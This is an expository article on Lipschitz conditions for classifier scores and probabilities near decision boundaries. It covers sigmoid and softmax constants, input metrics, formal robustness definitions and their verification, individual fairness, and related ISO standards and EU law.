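# Lipschitz conditions on classifier probabilities near the decision boundary

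## What does Lipschitz continuity say about a classifier's probabilities?

A function is Lipschitz continuous when there is a fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. The property is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the inequality that expresses this limit to his 1864 study of Fourier series. He later used it to determine when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

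Machine learning researchers apply the condition to classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as spam filters and models that screen chatbot requests for harm. Many classifiers compute a probability before choosing a category, and a Lipschitz condition limits how much that probability can change when the input changes slightly. The limit matters most near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the chosen category changes, because even a small change in probability there can change the category.

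### Scores, probabilities and labels

A classifier first computes a real-number score, also called a logit, for each class. It then converts the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, and uses those probabilities to choose a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless".

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a real case with two classes. Its subject is a platform built on a safety classifier, or guard model, which scores prompts and responses for harm. The model reads a text and computes one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe" as the first word of its answer. Writing z for a score, the probability of "unsafe" is

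p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

The label is "unsafe" if p reaches a threshold τ, which the operator chooses, and "safe" otherwise.

Suppose the scores are 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe". Then p is about 0.73, so the label is "unsafe" at a threshold of τ = 0.5 and "safe" at τ = 0.8. An operator can therefore move the decision boundary without changing the model. At τ = 0.5 the boundary consists of the inputs where the two scores tie, and at τ = 0.8 it consists of those where the "unsafe" score leads by ln 4, about 1.39.

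With more than two classes, the usual rule is to pick the class with the highest score. The gap between the highest score and the second highest is the score margin. It is easy to mistake this for a distance to the boundary, but the units are different. A margin of 1 may be far from the boundary if the scores change slowly with the input, and very close to it if they change fast. (A known Lipschitz constant converts one into the other, which is how it yields a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably stays the same.)

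Authors often write "Lipschitz classifier" without saying which of these objects they mean. Brau and colleagues state that they mean the scores, since a label that jumps at the boundary cannot be Lipschitz in the ordinary sense.

### What counts as a small change

A claim about small changes to an input requires a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to any two inputs. Two metrics are common for images, which computers store as lists of numbers. One is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The other is the largest absolute difference between any two corresponding numbers.

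Euclidean distance and the largest-coordinate metric can give very different values for the same change. Suppose a greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the image 0.28 in Euclidean distance but only 0.01 by the largest-coordinate metric, while changing a single pixel by 0.28 moves it 0.28 by both. A classifier whose output changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance may therefore change by up to 28L per unit of largest-coordinate distance. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the factor is about 388.

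Neither metric applies directly to text, because characters are discrete and two texts may differ in length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. Its Lipschitz condition limits how much the difference between two class scores can change per edit.

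Edit distance measures differences in spelling, though, which are a poor guide to differences in meaning. "I am now able to help" and "I am not able to help" are one edit apart, while a faithful paraphrase of either could be thirty edits away. A strict limit on how much the score can change per edit would push a classifier to give the two opposite sentences similar scores, but would barely constrain its score for the paraphrase.

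One can also measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model substitutes for words. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of language models compressed to very low numerical precision. Euclidean distance can be used again here, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any text. We can therefore apply a limit in that space to real prompts only once we know how far apart their embeddings are. In general, a statement such as "this classifier has Lipschitz constant 3" is incomplete without the metric.

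### The condition itself

Continuity is a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. A function f is continuous at x if f(x′) can be made as close as we like to f(x) by taking x′ close enough to x. This doesn't limit how fast f can change. For example, the square root function is continuous everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0.

The Lipschitz condition adds the rate:

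|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where d is the chosen metric. If f produces several numbers at once, a distance between outputs replaces the absolute value on the left. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. With L = 3, two inputs at distance 0.1 have outputs that differ by at most 0.3. Any number above the Lipschitz constant also satisfies the inequality, and in practice such an upper bound is usually all that anyone has. As Xu and colleagues note, computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

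The condition is global if it holds for every pair of inputs, and local if it holds only for inputs near a given one. For example, the function x² has slope 2x, so no single L works on the whole number line, but within 0.5 of the point x = 1 the constant is 3.

"Local" has two meanings in this literature. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, shrinks the neighbourhood to a point, so the local constant of a differentiable function is the size of its derivative there, and the global constant is the supremum of the local ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) imposes the Lipschitz bound throughout a ball of fixed radius r around each data point, so the function can still change quickly between the balls. This second condition rules out sharp changes anywhere inside a ball, whereas a function with a small derivative at one input can still change sharply a short distance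 away.

Some common network components satisfy only a local Lipschitz condition. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews such results for standard self-attention, which language models use to combine information from different words. Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant within any ball, but the constant grows with the size of the input, so there is no global constant.

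Papers on this subject often say "smooth" where they mean "Lipschitz with a small constant". In mathematics, "smooth" usually means that a function can be differentiated, often many times. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term" and explain that differentiability is not much use here because it is a very local property and doesn't limit how much a function can change. The function 1/(1 + exp(−1000x)) can be differentiated any number of times, yet it climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01. Conversely, the ReLU function max(0, x), a standard part of neural networks, has no derivative at zero, but its Lipschitz constant is 1.

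Optimization theory uses "smooth" in yet another sense, for functions whose derivative changes at a bounded rate. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives |x| as an example of a function that is Lipschitz but not smooth in this sense, and x² as one that is smooth but not Lipschitz. Below, "smooth" means Lipschitz.

### From scores to probabilities

For two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for p by exp(z_unsafe) gives

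p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = z_unsafe − z_safe.

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z))², which simplifies to p(1 − p), where p = σ(z). Two numbers that add up to 1 have their largest product when they are equal, so the slope is at most ½ × ½ = ¼, which it reaches only at z = 0. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives this proof and corrects earlier work that had put the Lipschitz constant at 1.

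| Score difference z | Probability of "unsafe" | Slope of the sigmoid | Label at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | safe |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | safe |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | unsafe |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | unsafe |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | unsafe |

When one function feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply to give an upper bound for the combination. So if the score difference z has constant K as a function of the input, then

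|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ ¼ · |z(x) − z(x′)| ≤ (K/4) · d(x, x′).

If the difference between the scores has Lipschitz constant K = 2, an input must move at least 0.2 before its probability can change by 0.1. If we know only that each score has constant K, the difference can have a constant as large as 2K, and the bound on the probability's constant becomes K/2.

The sigmoid is steepest where the scores tie, which is the decision boundary when the threshold is 0.5. At a probability of 0.99 its slope is 0.0099, about 1/25 of its slope at the boundary. A classifier that is confident on nearly all of its test inputs can therefore look very smooth when its probabilities are measured on those inputs, and still be steep at the boundary. The bound is also weak when K is large. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so with K = 400 the inequality rules nothing out for inputs more than 0.01 apart.

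The softmax generalizes the sigmoid to many classes, giving class i the probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. Nair proved that its Lipschitz constant is ½, where many earlier papers had assumed 1. This holds for every metric in the standard family, which includes the Euclidean and largest-coordinate metrics, as long as the same one is used for scores and probabilities. For two classes, this result agrees with the sigmoid's constant of ¼, because the ½ applies to the whole list of scores and the whole list of probabilities, while the ¼ applies to one score difference and one probability.

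Nair also gives the constant when all the scores are multiplied by a factor λ before the softmax, which is λ/2. Under the highest-score rule, this rescaling changes no label because the highest score stays the highest. A developer can therefore make the probabilities as smooth as they like by shrinking the scores, but every input that could flip the label before can still flip it. Smooth probabilities are evidence of a stable label only relative to the size of the score margins.

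*PSRT* (2025), a paper on speeding up guard models, uses the same chain of inequalities. It replaces the reasoning that a guard model would write for each request with a fixed text prepared in advance, and bounds the resulting error in the probability of "safe" by a constant times the embedding distance between the two pieces of reasoning. The derivation is sound, but it assumes that the scores are Lipschitz. The sigmoid automatically contributes a factor of ¼, so the hard part is finding K or forcing it to be small.

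### Why the question arose

Interest in the Lipschitz constants of neural networks grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard for a person to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures that look identical to a person, one of which a network correctly labels as a panda and the other as something else. Brau and colleagues, who include Battista Biggio, credit him and his co-workers with independently finding the same weakness as a problem in computer security.

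On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues could make a small network with two hidden layers misclassify every image by adding non-random distortions that averaged 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors, so it would have seemed perfectly stable in tests with random noise. This is one reason to want a limit that covers every direction of change, as a Lipschitz condition does.

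Szegedy and colleagues described the networks as "fairly discontinuous", which confuses the label with the scores. The label is discontinuous in any classifier that uses more than one label, but their own analysis shows that the networks' scores were continuous, though potentially very steep. They treated a network as a chain of layers and computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the bounds for the eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is roughly 790,000, leaving aside the normalization steps between layers. The analysis therefore could not rule out that a tiny change in the pixels would cause an enormous change in the scores.

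The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound on how much a network can amplify a change in its input, because it assumes that the change each layer amplifies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. Szegedy and colleagues said that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples, whereas small bounds (compared with the score margin) rule them out. The problem does not require depth either. Their single-layer linear classifiers failed at distortions of about the same size, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) objected that people often read the result as a flaw specific to deep networks, although linear classifiers have it too.

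## Which formal conditions require similar inputs to be classified similarly?

A Lipschitz bound is one of several conditions that require a classifier to treat similar inputs similarly. The conditions differ in what they constrain (labels, scores or probabilities) and in whether they apply around one input or everywhere. Researchers call nearly all of them "robustness", so a reader can't tell from that word alone what someone has proved. Below, δ is a distance between inputs and ε is a change in output, although many papers use ε for the input distance.

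### Constant labels

The most common condition concerns the label near one given input. In the version of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a classifier is δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if

label(x) = label(x₀) for every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ δ.

This condition rules out adversarial examples within δ of x₀. It doesn't constrain the labels of inputs further away, and it lets the scores change by any amount as long as the same class keeps the highest score. It also doesn't require the label to be right. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier that is confidently wrong at x₀ can meet the condition by giving every nearby input the same wrong label.

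Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish three versions of the condition for inputs x within distance δ of x₀. The classifier's label at x must match its own label at x₀, the true label of x₀, or the true label of x. The versions agree if the classifier is right at x₀ and the true label is the same for every input within that distance, but otherwise they can conflict. For example, "I am now able to help" and "I am not able to help" are one edit apart, but only the second is a refusal. If δ is one edit, a refusal classifier that labels both sentences correctly violates the two versions that refer to x₀. Only the version that uses the true label of x permits both correct labels, but checking it requires knowing the true label of every input within distance δ.

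The global version requires the same of every pair of inputs:

label(x) = label(x′) whenever d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives this condition as a possible definition of global robustness. It is usually too strong, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close, so some papers weaken it. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) exempts inputs where the winning class has only a small lead, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) lets the classifier abstain.

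### Limits on how much the scores change

Katz and colleagues dealt with the boundary differently, by constraining the scores instead of the label. In their definition, a network is (δ, ε)-globally robust in a region D if

|C(x₁, ℓ) − C(x₂, ℓ)| < ε for every label ℓ and all x₁, x₂ in D with d(x₁, x₂) ≤ δ.

C(x, ℓ), called the network's "confidence" that x has label ℓ, is the raw value of an output node, so it is a score rather than a probability. The label may change inside D as long as no score changes by ε or more between neighbouring inputs.

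This condition proved hard to check, so Katz and colleagues suggested a local version for the time being, in which x₁ is fixed at a given input x₀ and only x₂ varies. They tried it on a network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, at five arbitrary inputs with δ = 0.018. All five passed at ε = 0.03, four at ε = 0.02 and three at ε = 0.01. Whether the network counted as robust thus depended on the choice of ε, and the paper leaves open how to choose δ, ε and the test inputs.

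A Lipschitz bound limits the change in scores in proportion to the distance between the inputs: ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′), where F(x) is the list of scores at x and the bars denote a distance between two such lists. With L = 10, the scores may differ by 1 at distance 0.1 but only by 0.01 at distance 0.001. The (δ, ε) condition sets the same limit at both distances.

Papers differ on which points a local Lipschitz condition should compare. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares the centre of a ball, x₀, with each other point in the ball. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues) compares every two points in the ball, which is a stronger requirement. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) illustrates the difference with a function that equals x when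 x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. Its value at x is never further than |x| from its value at 0, so it satisfies the first condition at x₀ = 0 with L = 1, but it is discontinuous at every other point and so fails the second for any L.

A simpler function shows the same gap. Suppose a score is 0 until x = 0.5, rises linearly to 0.5 at x = 0.51, and then stays there. The score at any x differs from the score at x₀ = 0 by at most |x|, but its slope between 0.5 and 0.51 is 50. A check that only compares points with the centre can therefore miss a steep boundary elsewhere in the ball.

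### Limits on how much the probabilities change

With two labels, a Lipschitz bound on the probability is |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′). *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes an important condition of this type to address discrimination in decisions such as university admissions and credit offers. Its principle is that any two people who are similar for the purposes of a task should receive similar treatment. One example in the paper is an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups to determine which credit card each visitor would see.

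Let V be the set of people and A the set of possible outcomes. The classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes, and then draws that person's outcome at random from it. The condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y in V,

where d measures how different two people are for the task and D measures how different two distributions are. There is no separate constant L because it can be absorbed into d. A classifier that gives everyone the same distribution always satisfies the condition, however useless it may be. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it, which they can do efficiently by linear programming.

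The Lipschitz condition is a guarantee for individuals. A common alternative, statistical parity, requires a group to receive each outcome at the same rate as the population as a whole. Dwork and colleagues give examples that satisfy statistical parity but are blatantly unfair to individuals. Their own guarantee depends on how well the metric d measures similarity between individuals, and they call justifying the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They propose that the metric be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it.

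They consider two choices for D. Total variation is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

With two outcomes this is simply the difference between the two probabilities of "yes", so the condition becomes a Lipschitz bound on p. The other choice is the worst log-ratio, D_∞(P, Q), the largest value of |ln(P(a)/Q(a))| over all outcomes a. The two distances can rank the same changes very differently:

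| Probability of "yes" for two people | Total variation | Worst log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| 0.001 and 0.051 | 0.05 | 3.93 |

In the top row, the worst ratio comes from "no", whose probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45. In the bottom row, it comes from "yes", which becomes 51 times as likely. If "yes" means that a platform suspends someone's account, raising the probability of suspension from 0.1% to 5.1% gives the same total variation distance as raising it from 50% to 55%, but a log-ratio distance about 37 times as large.

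Dwork and colleagues see another advantage in the log-ratio. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the metric on people has to be scaled to put very dissimilar people at a distance close to 1. The log-ratio has no upper limit, and a large distance between two people imposes only a weak constraint. The log-ratio version also generalizes differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record was in the database. It becomes differential privacy when databases take the place of people and d is a constant times the number of records by which two databases differ.

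With two classes, a bound on the worst log-ratio is also a bound on the change in the score difference, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), up to a factor of 2. When p changes, the size of the change in z is the sum of the log-ratios for "yes" and "no", both taken as positive numbers, and the larger of the two is at least half that sum. Choosing between Dwork and colleagues' two distances therefore means, in effect, choosing whether to constrain the probability or the score difference.

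Dwork and colleagues' guarantee applies when the classifier draws outcomes at random. Suppose two people have probabilities of "yes" of 0.499 and 0.501, and an operator gives "yes" to everyone at 0.5 or above. The first person is then certain to get "no" and the second "yes", so the total variation distance between their outcomes is 1. Dwork and colleagues prove that any further processing of a drawn outcome preserves the condition, but their result doesn't cover a threshold because it acts on the probability itself.

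### Which conditions imply which

A condition that holds for all pairs of inputs also holds around each single input. The reverse fails because a classifier can behave well around every input that somebody checked and badly elsewhere. Four other implications hold in one direction only:

| Stronger condition | Weaker condition that follows | Why the reverse fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have Lipschitz constant L | Scores differ by at most Lδ between inputs within δ | A score can jump by less than Lδ between inputs that are arbitrarily close |
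| Score difference z has Lipschitz constant K | Probability has a constant of at most K/4 | If z = x², the slope of z has no limit, but that of p stays below 0.4 |
| Worst log-ratio is at most d(x, y) | Total variation is at most d(x, y) | Probabilities of 0 and 0.05 have total variation 0.05 but an infinite log-ratio |
| One class has probability above 0.5 throughout a ball | The label is constant in the ball | With three classes, a label can win throughout with probability 0.4 |

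A bound on the log-ratio between two distributions also bounds their total variation. If the largest absolute log-ratio is D, each outcome's probability under one distribution is at least exp(−D) times its probability under the other. The total variation is the total probability that outcomes lose in going from one distribution to the other, so it is at most 1 − exp(−D), which is never more than D.

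A fixed limit on score changes and a Lipschitz bound on scores differ mainly at short distances. Suppose the scores change by less than ε between any two inputs within δ of each other. If two inputs are 10δ apart and the region contains the straight line between them, we can divide the line into ten steps of length δ, so the scores change by less than 10ε. At long distances, the condition therefore works much like a Lipschitz bound with constant ε/δ, but at distances far below δ it allows any slope.

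Conditions on the output probabilities and conditions on the label do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with probability 51%. If a small perturbation lowers this to 49%, the output barely moves but the label changes to 9. If it raises the probability to 91%, the output moves a lot but the label stays the same. They argue that the label condition is wrong in both cases, but that depends on how the classifier is used. For an operator who blocks every request labelled "harmful", only the two-point fall matters, because it changes the label.

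The score margin connects the two kinds of condition. If every score changes by less than ε, the lead of the highest score over any other shrinks by less than 2ε, so the label cannot change at an input whose margin is at least 2ε.

Casadio and colleagues also tested the conditions on small networks that classify clothing and traffic signs. They let each pixel change by up to 0.1 and checked that the scores could change by no more than 10. An ordinary network passed this test for 0.5% of clothing images and no traffic signs. A network trained with a penalty for violating a Lipschitz condition passed for 100% and 97%. But the label it assigned was provably constant for only 34% of the clothing images and 4.5% of the traffic signs, as we should expect if many images have small score margins.

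No network in the experiment satisfied the Lipschitz condition around any image. Casadio and colleagues take this as evidence that the condition is strong, but their choice of L exaggerates the contrast with the fixed limit. They set L = 10, which permits a score change of only 1 at a distance of 0.1, a tenth of what the fixed limit permits. To isolate the effect of the proportional limit, they would have needed L = 100, which makes the two limits equal at that distance.

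### Why pairs are harder to verify than single inputs

To check a condition around one input x₀, a verifier can compute the network's output at x₀ once, then search for a single input x that violates the condition. When the condition covers all pairs of inputs, both inputs are unknown, and a violation consists of two runs of the network. Computer scientists call a condition on single runs a safety property and a condition that compares runs a hyperproperty. Mangal and colleagues note that methods for proving safety properties are more mature, and suggest that this may be why most work on robustness concerns one input at a time.

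Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for networks of ReLU units, needs more computation to compare pairs of inputs. Once we know which units pass their input on and which output zero, the network is linear and the problem is fairly easy, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Comparing pairs requires two copies of the network, so for a network with 300 units there are up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations instead of 2³⁰⁰.

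Reluplex avoids most of this work by deducing that some units can only be in one state. It can do this for many units when the input must stay in a small ball, but for far fewer when the input can range over a large region. In 2017 it could handle several hundred units for one-input conditions and only a few dozen for pairs. The slowest one-input proof in the aircraft experiment took 38,161 seconds (over ten hours) without parallel processing, while Reluplex found a violation at the same input and a stricter ε in 5 seconds.

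The gap is practical, because both tasks belong to the same complexity class in the worst case. Wurm proves that for ReLU networks, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, checking a fixed limit on output changes is co-NP-complete, whether the limit applies around one input or to all pairs. A violation is therefore easy to confirm once found, but no known method can efficiently prove in every case that none exists.

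A verification tool may be unable to express a Lipschitz condition. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) could not include the distance between inputs in the formula given to the verifier Marabou, so it instead checked a fixed limit on output changes around each training input. Any violation of that limit also violates the Lipschitz condition, but a network can pass the check and still violate the condition at shorter distances.

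Mangal and colleagues propose a weaker condition that need not hold for every pair of inputs. If two inputs drawn at random from a model of the data are within r of each other, they must satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with probability at least 1 − η, where η is a small number. This describes what ordinary users will encounter, provided that the model of the data is accurate. It gives much less protection against an attacker, who can search for the pairs that violate the inequality.

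### What standards and law require

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a network has a stated property. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed", and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies.

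For a classifier, the standard's stability criterion tests whether "a particular decision holds for every input in the domain". This is a constant-label condition on a specified set of inputs rather than a ball. In one of the standard's examples, a network should still recognize a car after any rotation of the image by up to 5 degrees. The standard recommends a stability criterion for any decision-making process that a neural network handles. Under its mandatory wording, a stability property "shall be expressed" to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, and the criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected stability. Users of the standard must therefore decide how large a change the network has to withstand.

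In the ISO/IEC draft of part 3, on statistical methods, which was circulated for comment in December 2025, stability again means "invariant output", while sensitivity can mean keeping the output within a certain neighbourhood, which is closer to the (δ, ε) condition. One suggested test for text is to swap neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors and check whether the output changes. A system passes if its failure rate stays below a threshold set in advance, so some violations are acceptable. The draft also mentions estimating a local Lipschitz constant, but recommends using that method to compare models and not as "an absolute assessment of the robustness".

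ISO/IEC's general definition of robustness differs from all of these conditions. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) traces it through several standards, where it is the ability or degree to which an AI system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A classifier could meet this definition while changing many labels if it corrected as many errors as it introduced.

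Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on how much an output may change. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15.

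## Can a sharp decision boundary satisfy a Lipschitz condition?

A decision boundary can be sharp in three senses. First, the label jumps at the boundary, so the label can't be a Lipschitz function of the input if the inputs form a connected space. Second, the probability may be steep there, which a Lipschitz condition allows if the constant L is large enough. Third, the boundary may have an exact location. A Lipschitz condition allows this too, because for any boundary, however jagged, there is a score with Lipschitz constant 1 that produces the same labels.

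### The label jumps

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the label from one class to the other. Any classifier that uses both labels must have such inputs if the input space contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, the space of all images of a given size, with brightness anywhere from 0 to 1, meets this condition.

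To prove this, write the labels as 0 and 1, and take an input a with label 0 and an input b with label 1. Whatever label the midpoint of the line from a to b has, one half of the line still has different labels at its two ends. Keep that half, find its midpoint, and repeat. After n halvings we have two inputs with different labels at distance D/2ⁿ, where D is the distance from a to b. A Lipschitz condition on the label would require

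1 ≤ L · D/2ⁿ for every n,

which is impossible because the right-hand side shrinks towards 0. For example, with D = 1 and L = 1000, ten halvings are enough. The two inputs are then 1/1024 apart, so the condition allows their labels to differ by at most 0.98, but they differ by 1.

The halves also shrink to a single point with inputs of both labels arbitrarily near it, so the label is not even continuous. More generally, a continuous function that takes only the values 0 and 1 must be constant on any connected space, meaning one that we can't divide into two non-empty open parts. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant of a classifier with its "class stability", the average distance from an input to the boundary.

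A similar argument rules out the global constant-label condition, under which any two inputs within δ of each other must have the same label. If we walk from a to b in steps no longer than δ, the label must stay the same at every step, so a and b must have the same label. This is a contradiction, because we chose a and b to have different labels. A smaller δ only makes the walk longer. With D = 1 and δ = 0.001, it takes 1,000 steps.

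*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* proves this result for every classifier with real-valued inputs and more than one label. Its example is a classifier trained on five numbers, of which 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, while 0.7 and 1 have label 1. The classifier labels all five correctly and has its boundary at about 0.6946. A check of the five training numbers would show a constant label within 0.005 of each, but the label is not constant within any positive distance of the boundary.

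*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* concludes that nobody can certify the robustness of such a classifier, and that a verifier is in error whenever it declares one robust. This goes too far. A proof that the label is constant within 0.005 of the input 0.7 stays valid whatever happens at 0.6946. The result only rules out a single distance that works for all inputs at once. Each input off the boundary can still have its own distance, which shrinks to zero as the input approaches the boundary. (Classifiers that abstain near the boundary, or choose their label at random there, can satisfy weaker versions of the global condition.)

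The paper has a stronger argument against tests on randomly chosen inputs. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 1% of them fall within 0.005 of this boundary, so a small random sample could easily miss it.

### A steep probability needs room

A probability can pass through all the values between 0 and 1, so it doesn't have to jump. A Lipschitz condition limits how quickly it can make the passage. Suppose that p(x) = p₁ and p(x′) = p₂, with p₂ larger. Then p₂ − p₁ ≤ L · d(x, x′), and dividing by L gives

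d(x, x′) ≥ (p₂ − p₁)/L.

A Lipschitz condition sets a lower bound on the width of the transition band, the region around the boundary where the probability passes from confidently low to confidently high. The bound holds wherever, and in whatever direction, an input crosses the band.

With L = 2, the probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of no less than 0.8/2 = 0.4. Only a straight ramp achieves this minimum, because the probability must rise at the maximum rate all the way. A sigmoid σ(kx) reaches its maximum slope, k/4, only at x = 0, so the steepest sigmoid allowed has k = 8. It reaches 0.9 where 8x = ln 9, or x ≈ 0.275, and 0.1 at x ≈ −0.275, so the same rise takes a distance of about 0.55.

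| Rise in probability | Narrowest possible band with L = 2 | Band of the sigmoid σ(8x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

The sigmoid flattens as it approaches 0 and 1, so very confident probabilities need much more room than the bound alone suggests.

We can also use the bound to find the smallest L that allows a given difference in probability. If a harmful input and a harmless one are 0.1 apart, and we want the classifier to give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then L must be at least 0.8/0.1 = 8. With a sigmoid, it must be about 11. If a developer insists on L = 2, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.2, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

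Ordinary networks can be far steeper than this. Brau and colleagues plot the score margin of a standard image classifier, ResNet-56, around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. The margin falls from 10.2 to 0 over a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. If the margin keeps that slope across the boundary and only the top two classes matter, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.1 within a distance of about 0.03, and its slope peaks at about 36.

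Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose a way to measure the band in a trained network. They draw a line from a training image to an altered version that the network assigns to another class, then measure the length of the part where the difference between the two classes' probabilities lies between two chosen values. The boundary thickness is the average of this length over many such lines. For σ(8x), with −0.8 and 0.8 as the chosen values, their formula gives the same 0.55 as above.

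In one comparison of three ways of training networks on CIFAR-10, boundaries were thickest after mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. They were thinner after standard training, and thinnest after training without the usual penalty on large weights. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, was also highest after mixup and lowest without the penalty. But thickness is a weaker condition than a Lipschitz bound because it is an average, so a boundary that is thick along most lines can still be very thin along the one that an attacker finds.

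### An exact boundary with a Lipschitz score

The location of the boundary doesn't depend on how steep the score is there. To see this, let B be the boundary of a classifier with two labels, and let d_B(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of B. The signed distance function is

s(x) = d_B(x) if the label of x is "harmful", and s(x) = −d_B(x) if it is "harmless".

For the classifier with its boundary at 0.6946, s(x) = x − 0.6946. If the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin and everything outside it is harmful, then s(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, where ‖x‖ is the distance from x to the origin.

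The sign of s(x) gives the original label everywhere except on the boundary, where s(x) = 0 and we need a separate rule. If all the boundary points were originally labeled "harmful", then labeling a point "harmful" when s(x) = 0 recovers every original label.

The signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1. There are two cases to check for inputs x and y:

- If x and y have the same label, let a be the boundary point nearest to y. Then d_B(x) ≤ d(x, a) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, a) = d(x, y) + d_B(y). So d_B(x) exceeds d_B(y) by at most d(x, y), and the same argument works with x and y exchanged.
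- If they have different labels, the straight line from x to y crosses the boundary at some point a. Then |s(x) − s(y)| = d_B(x) + d_B(y) ≤ d(x, a) + d(a, y) = d(x, y).

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary, but it does need the straight line to lie inside the input space. von Berg and colleagues state the result for any space in which a continuous path connects every two inputs, and this is too general. Imagine a horseshoe-shaped space whose tips are 0.1 apart, with one label on each arm. Their signed distance, which measures how far away the nearest input with the other label is, equals 0.1 at one tip and −0.1 at the other. The values differ by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, so the constant is at least 2. (It is never more than 2.)

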